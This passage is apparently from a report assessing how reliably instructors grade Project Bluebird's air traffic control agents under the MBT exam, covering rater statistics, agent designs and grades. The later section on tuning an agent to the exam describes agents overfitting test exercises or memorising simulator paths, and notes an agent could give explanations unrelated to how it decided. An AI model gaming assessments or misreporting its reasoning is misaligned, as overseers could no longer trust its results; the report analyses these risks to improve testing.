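Here m is the number of instructors. Each run's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every instructor ranks the runs identically and 0 if the totals are all equal.

W and the mean Spearman correlation express the same finding. Without ties, the mean correlation equals (mW − 1) / (m − 1), where m is the number of instructors, so seven instructors with a W of 0.64 must have a mean correlation of about 0.58. W is higher because seven instructors grading at random would average a W of about 0.14 but a mean correlation of zero.

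The researchers also ran a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffled the instructors' scores at random, which removes any real agreement, and recalculated both statistics each time. The real values were far outside the range of the shuffled ones, so chance does not explain the agreement. However, this test is easy to pass. If each instructor ranks 19 runs, seven instructors would need a mean correlation of only about 0.1.

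A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that instructors gave the same grades. If one instructor gives four runs 4, 4, 3 and 2 and another gives them 3, 3, 2 and 1, their grades correlate perfectly but they never give the same grade. Carvell and colleagues also calculated a version of the intraclass correlation that penalises such differences. They say that it gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they do not publish the values.

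They also compared each instructor's grades with the most common grade for that run and competency, and described the agreement as strong. This comparison somewhat overstates agreement, because each instructor's own grade helps determine the most common one. The measured agreement also depends on how varied the grades are. If 80% of all grades were Fully Achieved, two instructors who graded at random in that proportion would still match at least 64% of the time.

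### What 0.59 means for one instructor's grade

If the grades varied smoothly, two instructors whose grades had a correlation of 0.59 would put any two runs in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

The figure can also serve as a rough estimate of reliability, the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between runs. The other 41% would then come from the instructors. If grades had a standard deviation of 0.8 of a level, one instructor's grade would typically be off by about half a level. That is accurate enough to tell a good run from a poor one, but it leaves a single instructor's choice between Mostly and Partly Achieved uncertain, and that choice can decide the exam.

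Research on counselling suggests how often raters with a similar correlation choose the same grade. In one part of *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts rated the same 24 sessions, with a mean correlation of 0.56. Two experts gave the same rating 47% of the time and were within one point of each other 97% of the time. The proportions would differ on another scale, but one-level disagreements are probably common in MBT too.

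The estimate of 0.59 is imprecise. If we treat it as an intraclass correlation from 19 runs and seven instructors, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

### How much more instructors would help

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of several ratings:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one instructor and k is the number of instructors. With r at 0.59, three instructors give 3 × 0.59 / (1 + 2 × 0.59), or 0.81.

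| Instructors grading the same run | Estimated reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the second and third instructors. Averaging instructors' grades within one competency does not conflict with the rule against averaging across competencies.

The formula assumes that the instructors are equally reliable, grade independently and make unrelated errors, which tend to cancel out. Instructors who discuss a run before grading it will agree more, but each extra grade will add less information. They should submit their reports before discussing the run.

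Errors do not cancel out if instructors hold different views of what good control is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports this problem among three experts who rated AI responses. The reliability of one expert was only 0.27, and the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. They differed systematically because they had different principles about what an AI should do. Controllers share far more training and written procedure than these experts did, but they could still disagree in this way about separation. If some instructors accept a climb with a 40-second margin and others never would, the average grade depends on which instructors do the grading. The college would have to set a rule, since adding instructors would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

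The three reports in an MBT exam do not provide the reliability of 0.81, because they cover three different runs. If one instructor writes all three, that person's strictness affects every report. It is hard to tell a strict instructor from a hard exercise when three instructors write one report each. It would be better for each of three instructors to grade all three runs independently, which is easy to arrange with recordings and takes four and a half hours of watching in total. If instructors are scarce, the examiner could seek extra grades only for Safety and for any competency near the borderline.

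When instructors disagree, the assessor should replay the moment in question before settling on a grade. One of them may simply have missed something.

### What the study leaves unsaid

Carvell and colleagues found no appreciable difference in how consistently instructors graded agents and trainees. This is encouraging, because instructors might have found software harder to judge. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 19 runs were by agents. If about half were, the reliability for agents could be 0.2 or 0.3 lower than for trainees without the study detecting it.

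They also do not report whether the instructors knew which runs were by agents. Equal consistency does not rule out bias, since all seven instructors could grade agents one level too harshly and still agree perfectly. Replaying every run in BluebirdDT puts trainees and agents on the same display, which makes it possible to hide who was controlling, though an agent's style might still reveal it. Examiners could ask instructors after each run to guess whether an agent was controlling, and check whether the runs they attributed to agents got lower grades.

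It is also unclear whether the correlations were calculated separately for each competency or from pooled grades. If instructors generally grade Safety lower than Coordination, pooling would produce a correlation even if they couldn't tell good runs from bad ones. Separate figures would also show whether agreement is weaker for Planning, where the instructor has to infer intentions.

The study tested the instructors' grades but not the assessor's final decision, which determines the result. Giving two assessors the same set of reports would be a simple way to test whether they reach the same result.

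Hawk's rules draw partly on discussions with instructors. An instructor who helped shape an agent should not grade it. The regulation already bars assessors from assessing when their objectivity may be affected.

### How reliably experts rate human controllers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has studied the same problem with human controllers. Its older form for grading controllers in the field had three grades and no room for comments on the front. Sollenberger, Stein and Gromelski (1997), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form*, explain that controllers worried when they saw an evaluator writing, so evaluators tended to rely on memory. An automated agent doesn't react this way, so an instructor can write as many notes as they like while watching it.

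Sollenberger and colleagues designed a form for approach controllers with 24 scales, each listing actions that an observer should look for. They tried a ten-point scale, found that observers could not make such fine distinctions, and settled on eight points. Vardaman and Stein (1998), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form*, adapted the form for en route controllers, whose work is closer to MBT. *Measuring Air Traffic Controller Performance in a High-Fidelity Simulation* (Manning, 2000) describes a larger study of 107 en route controllers, 24 of whom were graded by pairs of raters.

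| Study | Raters | Training for raters | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sollenberger and colleagues | 6 | 4 days | 0.90 for the overall score, 0.01 to 0.90 across the form |
| Vardaman and Stein | 9 | 4 days | 0.65 for the overall score, 0.27 to 0.74 for single scales |
| Manning | 14 | Up to about 3 weeks, including a pilot test | About 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the competency |
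| Carvell and colleagues | At least 7 per run | Not reported | 0.59 (mean Spearman correlation) |

Manning's published figures of 0.83 to 0.95 are for the average of two raters, so the table converts them with the Spearman-Brown formula. Because the studies use different statistics, small gaps between their figures mean little. MBT's figure is close to that of Vardaman and Stein. It is also within the range of older research that Sollenberger and colleagues review, where two studies found reliabilities of 0.23 to 0.58 and 0.06 to 0.72.

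The 0.90 figure may be hard to repeat. The observers watched 20 recordings of only four controllers, so they saw each controller at least four times and may have been rating the person as well as the run. An instructor who comes to recognise an agent's style could do the same.

Vardaman and Stein think technical problems with their replays most likely caused the lower agreement. The overall score was also much less reliable in exercises with ordinary routes (0.10), where controllers had to intervene more, than in those with direct routes (0.67). Both figures are rough because each group contained only a few runs, but they are a good reason to report agreement separately for each MBT exercise.

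When the supervisors in that study scored the same run twice, their first and second overall scores correlated at 0.87. Their standards were fairly stable but differed from one another's. An examiner unsure of a grade will therefore learn more by asking a second instructor than by asking the first to watch again.

### Training instructors to use the same standard

The training in Manning's study was unusually thorough. Raters took turns controlling traffic and grading each other, watched performances with deliberate errors, and had a written guide to awkward cases. One rule in the guide capped the separation score at 2 out of 7 for a controller who made one operational error, such as a loss of separation, and at 1 for a controller who made two. Of the competencies, raters agreed most on separation, probably in part because of this rule.

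MBT has no published equivalent. Carvell and colleagues say that a single perceived safety error is often enough to lower a grade severely, so instructors may still differ on when it should. The college could, for example, cap a run's grade at Mostly Achieved for one failure to ensure separation and at Not Achieved for a loss of separation. Such a rule would improve agreement but leave less room for judgement, since a failure with a ten-second margin would have the same cap as a less serious one with two minutes to spare.

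More detailed descriptions of the grades might help too. Cole, LaRose and colleagues (2025), in *Development of the FAA Air Traffic Controller Academy Graduate Competency Model*, set out to write examples of behaviour for each level of each competency. MBT uses the same four general descriptions for every competency, so each instructor has to decide what counts as a "minor" error in Planning. General descriptions can work. Sollenberger and colleagues also used them, but their observers spent about an hour discussing each of six practice recordings.

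Training instructors may not be enough to make them grade each competency separately. In Manning's study, the ratings for different competencies correlated at 0.80 to 0.97. Good controllers may be good at everything, or the raters may have formed a general impression of each controller and applied it to every competency. Examiners could check for the second possibility by having some instructors grade only Safety and others only Planning, then seeing whether the grades still correlate.

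The 19 runs from the agreement study would make good training material for new instructors. Each run has grades from at least seven instructors, and the average of those grades should be much more reliable than any one person's grade. A new instructor could grade several runs, compare their grades with the averages and discuss the differences before examining an agent.

Grading standards can also drift during a long session. One supervisor in Vardaman and Stein's study became so angry at the controllers' performance that the supervisor felt their own grading was getting harsher. The controller in the study by Procter and colleagues who grew steadily more negative about an agent may also have been judging more harshly. The assessor can legitimately fail an agent for repeated faults, but those faults should not lower an instructor's grade for a run in which the agent did well. Examiners can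 vary the order of the runs between instructors and repeat an early run at the end of the day to see whether its grade has fallen.

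## What happened when agents took the exam

Two of Project Bluebird's agents, Hawk and Falcon, sat the exam in January 2025, and both failed. A revised Hawk sat it again in August 2025. It was satisfactory in three of the four competencies but not in Safety, so it failed. Project Bluebird appears to have published no other MBT grades.

Richard Cannon of NATS told CANSO that the team had developed each agent just far enough to test its potential, and that passing was not the aim. Both agents received the same traffic information and could issue the same instructions, but they chose instructions differently, which explains much of the pattern in their grades.

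### How Hawk chooses a clearance

Hawk is a decision tree, a program that checks the traffic against a fixed series of conditions and issues the clearance that matches the results. According to Carvell and colleagues, its developers based the rules on training materials, interviews with experts, and discussions with instructors about the practice exercises.

One of the tree's two main sets of rules keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts. The other is meant to shorten each aircraft's route and the time it spends below its cruising level. For BAW123 and AEU666, the first set might stop BAW123 at FL320, and the second would send it higher once AEU666 had passed. Hawk can also combine instructions, and in one exercise it gave two aircraft complementary headings so that they could swap levels safely.

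Instructors recognise these techniques because they teach them, but a standard technique is not safe in every situation. Kent and colleagues describe Project Bluebird's rules-based agent, apparently Hawk, as reacting to traffic with fixed rules and simulating only a short way ahead. They warn that such agents generally rely on the assumption that a standard manoeuvre will work whenever the aircraft are in a familiar arrangement. The manoeuvre may resolve one conflict but create a worse one several minutes later.

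### How Falcon chooses a plan

Falcon searches for a good plan instead of following rules. It describes each aircraft's path through the sector as a list of waypoints with a flight level at each. If a path has three waypoints, each with two coordinates and a level, the plan for one aircraft is nine numbers, and a plan for five aircraft is 45.

Falcon adjusts these numbers with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. The algorithm generates a batch of candidate plans, each of the form

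x = m + σz

where m is the current best guess, σ is the size of the changes to try, and z is a random draw from a normal distribution with covariance matrix C. The program scores every candidate and replaces m with a weighted average of the best ones. It also updates σ and C. The matrix records which changes work well together. For example, moving one waypoint to the left may help only if the next one moves too. The program then generates another batch and repeats the process until the plans stop improving or it runs out of time.

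According to Procter and colleagues, when an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for the most efficient plan for that aircraft alone. It then identifies the other aircraft that this plan affects, the aircraft that affect those, and so on, and optimises the whole group together. If BAW123 affects AEU666 and AEU666 affects a third aircraft, Falcon replans all three. This should produce compatible plans, but the search gets harder as the group grows.

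### The grades

The assessor gave these final grades for each set of three runs.

| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination | Exam result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Fail |

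The final grades don't show everything the agents achieved in January. Carvell and colleagues report that both agents scored above the minimum in every competency in the individual runs. Hawk also scored higher than Falcon for Controlling, although both were ultimately graded unsatisfactory.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade. That is fair as a count of the competencies still to pass, but less convincing as a measure of the work remaining, because Safety was the one competency that Hawk's developers had not brought up to standard after seven months. Pepper and colleagues also write that current agents are nearing the performance of human controllers in routine situations. The exam is weak support for that claim, since it tests what NATS expects of beginners after five months.

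### How Hawk's grades improved

Hawk's developers had the assessors' comments to work with. Hawk improved in three competencies, and Carvell and colleagues describe a specific change to the program for two of them.

| Competency | Comment after the first attempt | Change to Hawk | Comment in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Aircraft missed their exit levels three times in two runs, once by a wide margin | It gives more priority to reaching exit levels efficiently | Every aircraft reached its exit level |
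| Planning | Hawk had short-term plans for conflicts but did not always consider the bigger picture | It identifies conflicts earlier and positions aircraft in advance | Hawk planned ahead and used a consistent method |
| Controlling | None published | None described separately | None published |

Hawk's original rules may explain the missed exit levels. They favoured short routes and as little time as possible below cruising level. An aircraft leaving the sector at a lower level needs to start descending early enough, and may need a longer route to lose height. The aircraft that missed its level by a wide margin was too high, which fits this explanation, though Carvell and colleagues do not say what caused the error.

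The Planning comment from January was harder to turn into code. The assessor wrote that plans "did not always feel fully developed", which does not identify a particular rule to change. The developers had to work out what would make a plan look more developed, and chose earlier detection and positioning. Those changes may also have helped with Controlling, because a well-positioned aircraft needs fewer corrections later.

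The improvement in Coordination is the easiest to trust, because anyone with the logs can check whether an aircraft reached its exit level. The number of misses fell from three to zero. The improvement in Planning depends more on who was judging. Carvell and colleagues do not report whether the same instructors graded both rounds, and a more lenient instructor in August could account for part of the change. The August exam also probably reused January's exercises, so some of the gain may be specific to those exercises.

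A better comparison would mix recordings of the January version into the August grading session without telling the instructors which version they were watching. If the January runs received the same grades as before, lenient grading would be unlikely to explain the August results. Testing both versions on exercises for which the developers had never received feedback would show whether the changes worked more generally.

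### Why Safety did not improve enough

In the published Safety comments, Falcon's assessor found no loss of separation in any of its exercises but noted "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk's assessor wrote that aircraft stayed separated throughout, but counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

The unsafe clearance involved what the assessor called "retrospective headings". This probably means Hawk issued a clearance first and only later gave the headings that made it safe. Suppose Hawk cleared BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level and turned AEU666 away one radar update (six seconds) later. The aircraft might never come close, but during those six seconds their separation would depend on an instruction Hawk had not yet given. A controller would turn AEU666 first, check that the turn was working, and then climb BAW123.

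Carvell and colleagues do not say whether this comment comes from January or August. If it is from August and covers all three runs, the revised Hawk still made a safety error about every 13 minutes. If it is from January, the revised Hawk may have made far fewer errors and still received the same final grade, because a single error can severely lower a Safety grade. A count of errors for each round would show whether Hawk's safety had improved, which the grades alone cannot do.

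Safety is probably harder to fix than Coordination because it has no single target. For Coordination, Hawk can compare its plan with one number for each aircraft, the exit level. To ensure separation, it would have to check every clearance against slow climbs, lost radio contact and pilots who act late. Its developers could write stricter rules for particular situations, but they would have to anticipate them all.

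Making Hawk more cautious overall would not necessarily help either. The August assessor noted that Hawk used safe initial levels, so it was already cautious at least some of the time. The controllers who watched Hawk for Procter and colleagues thought it was too cautious about an aircraft that was barely catching up with another. They may have seen a different version, but an agent can be too cautious in one kind of encounter and not cautious enough in another. Hawk's developers need to know which kinds of encounter caused the seven errors.

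### Why Falcon passed only Coordination

The agreed exit is a constraint in Falcon's optimisation, so Falcon cannot trade it against anything else. Suppose the agreed level for BAW123 is FL350. One plan delivers it at FL350 after an extra 2 miles, and a shorter plan delivers it at FL340. If missing the level only added a penalty to the score, Falcon could still choose the shorter plan, but the constraint rules that plan out.

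As a result, Falcon got a perfect score for Coordination. The exam also made the constraint easier to meet, because exit levels were fixed and achievable and aircraft performance did not vary randomly. The score shows that Falcon could meet known exit conditions under those circumstances, but it is weaker evidence that Falcon could have coped with an aircraft that climbed too slowly to reach its level.

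Controlling was different because the assessors looked for recognisable technique, which is hard to express as a constraint. An optimiser does not favour the standard technique unless its developers reward it. Falcon would choose the slightly more efficient of two safe paths to the same exit, even if an instructor would find the other much easier to follow.

Safety was also supposed to be a requirement in Falcon's optimisation, but the assessors found that Falcon often failed to ensure it. This is probably because Falcon checked whether aircraft would stay apart on their predicted paths, whereas the assessors wanted them to stay apart even if the prediction was wrong. Carvell and colleagues do not publish the exact requirement, so this is uncertain. If the explanation is right, a better optimiser would not have raised the Safety grade, and the developers would have had to change what it was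 optimising.

Falcon's failure in Planning is harder to explain, since Falcon plans an aircraft's whole route. Falcon might be the unnamed agent whose long-term planning suffered when the team shortened its planning horizon for the exam. That fits Falcon better than Hawk, which does not plan beyond its next clearance. But Cannon told CANSO that the unnamed agent also struggled with teamwork, and Falcon passed Coordination. He also expected that agent to be tested again later in the year, and the only published second attempt is Hawk's. Without a comment on Falcon's planning, its failure could reflect either its method or the computer it ran on.

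### Mallard's design and early tests

Mallard, Project Bluebird's agent for airspace with predefined GPS-guided routes, combines features of both approaches. Like Hawk, it uses techniques that experts have approved, but it searches for a plan that works for the whole sector. Kent and colleagues published the design in January 2026, before Mallard had taken the full exam.

Mallard starts with an efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates them together. When it finds a conflict, it classifies the two aircraft by whether they are level, climbing or descending, by the angle between their tracks, and by their relative speeds. There are four vertical arrangements, three kinds of track and three speed categories, which makes 36 possible classes. Each class has a ranked list of solutions drawn from a library:

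1. Move both aircraft to lanes on the same side of their routes.
2. Descend one aircraft below the conflict.
3. Climb one aircraft above it, if the lower level is unavailable.
4. Separate the aircraft laterally while they exchange levels, then return them to their routes.
5. Match their speeds and have one follow the other.

The library can also hold more strategies, and the order in which Mallard tries them depends on the conflict. When a faster aircraft is behind a slower one, Mallard starts with speed control or a temporary lane change.

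Mallard tries the highest-ranked solution and changes only the part of each plan that caused the conflict. It then simulates the sector again and deals with any remaining conflict in the same way. If it reaches its limit of three successive fixes without a safe plan, it undoes the latest fix and tries the next solution on the list. It accepts the first complete plan that passes its safety checks, even if a later one would have been more efficient.

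This search could be slow. If five solutions were available for every conflict and none led to a safe plan, Mallard would have to simulate the sector 156 times before the search ended. Each simulation can cover up to an hour of traffic. BluebirdDT can run a single sector at 50 times normal speed, so an hour-long simulation would take 72 seconds, much longer than the six seconds between radar updates. Mallard's rules eliminate many of the options, and Kent and colleagues expect most conflicts to have simple solutions. They also suggest testing several solutions in parallel, but they report no timings. The January exam showed that an agent's planning can suffer when it has to keep up with an instructor watching in real time.

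Mallard's developers presented its conflict classes and ranked solutions to working UK controllers and instructors, then talked through examples on the simulator. The controllers said Mallard's logic broadly matched their own reasoning and the manoeuvres were sound for the conflicts they saw. Their comments led to several changes in the rankings and settings.

These walkthroughs are a good way to find unsuitable techniques before an exam, but they are much easier than the exam. The controllers could judge each solution on its own, whereas an instructor in MBT watches 30 minutes of traffic in which earlier decisions affect later ones. Kent and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or how many examples they saw.

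The developers have also run Mallard on a small subset of the MBT scenarios, mostly basic ones with isolated conflicts. These early tests indicated that it could find conflicts and resolve them without causing others. Kent and colleagues plan to test it on the full syllabus, measure safety and efficiency, and have instructors compare its solutions with those of human controllers.

Examiners may need to adapt a full exam for Mallard, which relies on parallel lanes. Kent and colleagues show a training sector with these lanes added, but none of the eleven instructions that Pepper and colleagues list for BluebirdDT is for joining a lane. If examiners provide such an instruction, Mallard will have an option that Hawk and Falcon lacked, so its grades will not be directly comparable with theirs.

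### Reinforcement learning agents

Project Bluebird has also trained agents by reinforcement learning, but none has a published MBT grade. Pepper and colleagues wrote that the project had developed five mature agents, including some trained this way, and that the two exam rounds covered only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an online case study about how to assure such a system, states that an agent "has completed simulation-based qualification" using MBT. This is best read as part of the case study's hypothetical scenario, so it should not be cited as a pass. The scenario, described as a plausible near future, places the agent in a supervised trial with live traffic, and the discussion questions include whether the agent should be assessed under MBT at all.

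The published experiments are much simpler than the exam. In the action-stacking study, Carvell and colleagues trained an agent to keep two aircraft apart in an artificial sector. It first practised following routes for 2 million steps, then trained for another 30 million with a penalty for unsafe separation. At six seconds a step, the second stage was 50,000 hours of simulated traffic.

Two versions of the agent each completed 100 test runs. The version with merged 10-degree turns had one loss of separation, while the version that chose from 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, had nine. The smaller set of actions seems to have made safe behaviour easier to learn. But one loss in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 5%, and the runs had only two aircraft.

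The safety penalty was closer to the exam's standard than a count of losses of separation. It projected both aircraft forward and penalised the agent if they were due to pass too close together, even if they were still far apart. The published test result, however, counts losses of separation, so it does not show how often the agent failed to ensure separation.

In the run the researchers illustrate, the two aircraft flew towards each other and passed 18 nautical miles apart, more than three times the minimum. An instructor would consider that distance safe but might well mark the agent down for unnecessary turns. Both aircraft stayed at FL300 throughout. The researchers trained another agent to climb and descend, but with only one aircraft in the sector. Neither agent had to solve a problem like BAW123's climb through AEU666's level, which trainees meet on the Basic course.

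### Trials since August 2025

The most recent published study of Hawk and Falcon is by Procter and colleagues, from November 2026. The controllers in the study did not grade the agents under MBT, but they frequently judged that both fell short of good controlling. Technique that earns a beginner a satisfactory grade may not satisfy a working controller. The study does not show that Hawk had got worse since August 2025, because the controllers were applying a different standard and the researchers do not report which version of Hawk the controllers watched.

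Project Bluebird also planned a trial with live traffic data. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, described an earlier trial in which an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London. Human controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above, then commented on the agent's performance. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising, but the article includes no grades or error counts.

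The next step was to be a "shadow" trial in 2026. An agent would receive live information from the control centre and instruct simulated copies of the aircraft while controllers handled the real ones. The researchers would then compare the agent's handling with the controllers'. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

Such a trial would test the agent on real traffic without putting any aircraft at risk, but comparing the agent with the controller would get harder as the trial went on. If the controller turned AEU666 and the agent stopped BAW123's climb instead, the real and simulated aircraft would soon be in different places, and the two would be solving different problems. Assessors would then have to judge the agent's later decisions by the traffic situation it had created, much as they do in MBT.

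## What a pass would and would not show

No published result shows an agent passing MBT. Pepper and colleagues note that passing the Basic course only allows a person to move on to advanced training.

### What comes after the Basic course

Each later stage covers something the Basic exam leaves out. The UK has no such sequence for agents, so the counterparts in this table are suggestions.

| Stage for a person | What it adds | Possible counterpart for an agent |
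|---|---|---|
| Rating training | The full procedures for one type of control | Exams that include the negotiation, radio work and other criteria missing from MBT |
| Student licence | Medical fitness, adequate English and a minimum age | A registered version of the software on a specified computer, with tested data feeds |
| Unit training | Real traffic, with an instructor who can take over | A shadow trial, then a trial in which a controller approves every clearance |
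| Unit endorsement | Permission to control particular sectors | A separate assessment for each sector |
| Monthly practice | Recent experience | Regular tests on recent traffic from the same sector |
| Renewal at least every three years | A fresh check of competence | A new assessment after any change to the software, the airspace or the rules |

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. They explain that every sector has its own kind of traffic, so controllers must qualify on the sector they will work. Controllers must also spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay qualified. Software does not get out of practice, but a new route can create traffic that the agent has never been tested on, even if nobody has changed its code.

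An agent can also be copied, and every copy has the same weaknesses, whereas those of newly qualified controllers probably vary. Wrongly passing an agent could therefore do more harm than wrongly passing a trainee, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence.

Even full qualification earns a controller only a basic level of trust. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers work more formally and cautiously with a newly qualified colleague, and make their intentions more explicit. They adjust as they learn how the colleague works. An agent that had passed only the first course would start with much less trust than a newly qualified controller.

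### How little 90 minutes can show

Suppose an agent makes serious errors independently of one another, at an average rate of λ an hour. The probability that it makes none in T hours is

P(no errors) = e^(−λT)

Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest error rate that an error-free test leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The three half-hour runs in MBT make T equal to 1.5, so the bound is two errors an hour. An agent that averaged one serious error an hour would have a 22% chance of making none during the exam, and an agent that averaged one every ten hours would have an 86% chance.

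| Error rate to rule out, per sector hour | Error-free hours needed | Computer time at 50 times normal speed | Time for an instructor to watch, in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 minutes | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 36 minutes | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 hours | 7.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 hours | 75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 days | 750 |

One loss of separation in 1,000 hours would still be far too many. Pepper and colleagues write that the London centre typically has between 5 and 15 sectors or groups of sectors open at a time. If ten were open around the clock, that would be 240 sector hours a day, and at that rate the centre would have a loss of separation about every four days.

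The 3,000 hours also have to differ from one another. The college's exercises contain no random variation, so an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation would repeat each run exactly. Running such an agent through the three exercises 2,000 times would take 3,000 simulated hours but provide no more evidence than the first 90 minutes.

A short exam can provide much stronger evidence for failing an agent than for passing one. Hawk's assessor counted seven safety errors. If that count covers all three runs, a total of 90 minutes, the true rate is at least about 2.2 errors an hour, with 95% confidence.

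#### Comparing the result with official safety targets

Official targets use different units. ESARR 4, a Eurocontrol safety requirement, allows air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million flight hours. If a sector averages 15 aircraft, each sector hour includes 15 flight hours, so the limit is about one accident in 4.3 million sector hours.

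To show a rate below that limit, an agent would need about 13 million error-free sector hours, which would take one machine 29 years at 50 times normal speed, or a thousand machines 11 days. But the target is for accidents, while the simulator records losses of separation. Very few of those end in a collision, so applying the target to them would be much too strict.

A fair comparison would need an estimate of how often a loss of separation leads to an accident. It would also need the agent's share of the permitted risk, since the target covers the whole system, including radar and radios. Without both figures, examiners should report losses of separation per sector hour and the average number of aircraft, and should not convert the result into an accident risk.

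### Whether the exam measures the same skill in a machine

The college can keep its exam short partly because it knows a lot about the people who take it. They have passed a selection process and spent five months with instructors. They also have abilities that nearly every adult has, such as noticing that something looks odd, so the exam doesn't need to test them.

Carvell and colleagues mention that researchers have tested language models on the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam, and they see MBT as a similar use of a professional standard. But those exams also leave some abilities untested, because examiners can reasonably assume that human candidates have them. A bar exam, for example, does not check whether a lawyer will notice that a client has misunderstood a question. This leaves a gap in the evidence when the candidate is a machine.

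#### Bad data and emergencies

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that a gap in radar coverage or an outdated flight plan could make an agent's advice unreliable without any obvious sign. Suppose BAW123's reported position freezes for one minute while the aircraft flies on at 480 knots, covering 8 nautical miles. A controller would probably notice that the symbol had stopped moving, but an agent might keep directing other traffic around a place BAW123 had already left. MBT supplies complete data at every step, so it can't show whether an agent would notice such a fault.

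None of the 39 criteria in scope mentions an emergency either. Suppose BAW123 is at FL350, directly above AEU666 at FL330, when it loses cabin pressure and dives at 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft are less than 1,000 feet apart vertically after ten seconds, which is less than two radar updates. The agent has to turn AEU666 immediately, even though BAW123 has departed from its clearance and the agent's plan is useless.

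Pepper and colleagues agree that a full safety evaluation should include rare events such as radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission. Someone currently has to set these up by hand in BluebirdDT. Examiners could add a few to the exam and report the results separately, since the Basic grades do not cover these events.

#### Asking why, and changing one thing

An instructor can ask a trainee why they stopped BAW123 at FL320. The answer may reveal whether the trainee understood the risk or was copying a technique from an earlier exercise. The case study raises the question of what would count as an equivalent explanation from an agent. An agent could give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it chose the clearance.

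An examiner can test an agent in a way that is impossible with a trainee, by returning it to the same moment, changing one detail and running it again with no memory of the first attempt. If the agent stopped BAW123 from climbing because of AEU666, it should let BAW123 climb when AEU666 is 50 miles away. It should do about as well if the examiner changes the callsigns or mirrors the sector from left to right. A large drop in its grades after those changes would suggest that it had learned features of the original exercise that have nothing to do with controlling.

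### Tuning an agent to the exam

Developers can tune an agent to withheld exercises without seeing them, because the instructors' reports describe what went wrong. In an extreme case, they could write a special rule for each of the seven errors that Hawk's assessor counted. The agent would then make no errors in those exercises but as many as before in new ones.

The broader changes to Hawk should help in other exercises too. But Carvell and colleagues do not say whether the August exam reused January's exercises, so nobody outside the project can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones.

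Tuning can also happen unintentionally. Pepper and colleagues warn that if a simulation has no random variation, many machine learning methods learn the exact paths its aircraft follow and then do poorly with real traffic. Examiners can check for this by varying climb rates slightly and seeing whether the agent's results get much worse.

Repeated attempts are another problem. In the earlier example of grading errors, an agent that deserved to fail one competency had about a 7% chance of passing. If developers entered five such versions, the chance of at least one passing would be about 30%. A trainee with an unsatisfactory practical result fails the course, but developers can keep submitting new versions. Reports of a pass should therefore list every earlier attempt, including any the developers regarded as practice.

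Detailed feedback is still one of the most useful things MBT offers developers. Examiners can continue to provide it by using one set of exercises for development, with full reports, and a separate set for the final exam. Once developers have read the reports on the final exam, its exercises should move to the development set.

### The designers' case for the exam

Carvell and colleagues argue that assessment needs human experts because good controlling is hard to express in numbers. They contrast MBT with a common way of testing automated cars, in which a program generates many scenarios and checks the outcomes. Pepper and colleagues likewise argue that neither this method nor mathematical proof is enough alone, because neither captures the judgements trained controllers make in context.

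The 2025 results support them, since an automatic count of losses of separation would have missed the failures the assessors found. This is good evidence against scoring safety only by losses of separation, but weaker evidence against automatic scoring in general, because a program that checked whether separation was ensured might have found the same errors. Project Bluebird has not published a comparison between such a program and the assessors.

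Pepper and colleagues say their aim is to find out how mature the technology is and where its limits lie. They do not present MBT as a certificate, and they say live use would require much more technical and regulatory work. Three runs can be enough for their purpose, because a developer does not need 3,000 hours to learn that an agent keeps missing its exit levels.

Carvell and colleagues describe MBT as grounded in a "regulator-certified" curriculum, but the CAA approved that curriculum for teaching people. The paper does not report that the CAA has approved MBT for assessing software. A headline saying that an agent had "passed the air traffic controllers' exam" would be misleading, because the agent would have skipped most of the radio work and taken only the first in a series of assessments.

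### What other evidence a pass needs

#### Large-scale simulation

Simulation can provide the thousands of hours that instructors cannot watch. Examiners still need to choose those hours carefully, because a simulation of ordinary traffic will include few rare events. If one sector hour in 1,000 includes a radio failure, 3,000 ordinary hours will include only about three such hours.

A better approach is to simulate a radio failure in each of 300 hours. If the agent loses separation in 30 of them, its failure rate during radio failures is 10%. Multiplying this by the one-in-1,000 chance of a radio failure gives about one loss in 10,000 sector hours from this cause. The estimate is only as accurate as the radio failure rate, which has to come from operational records.

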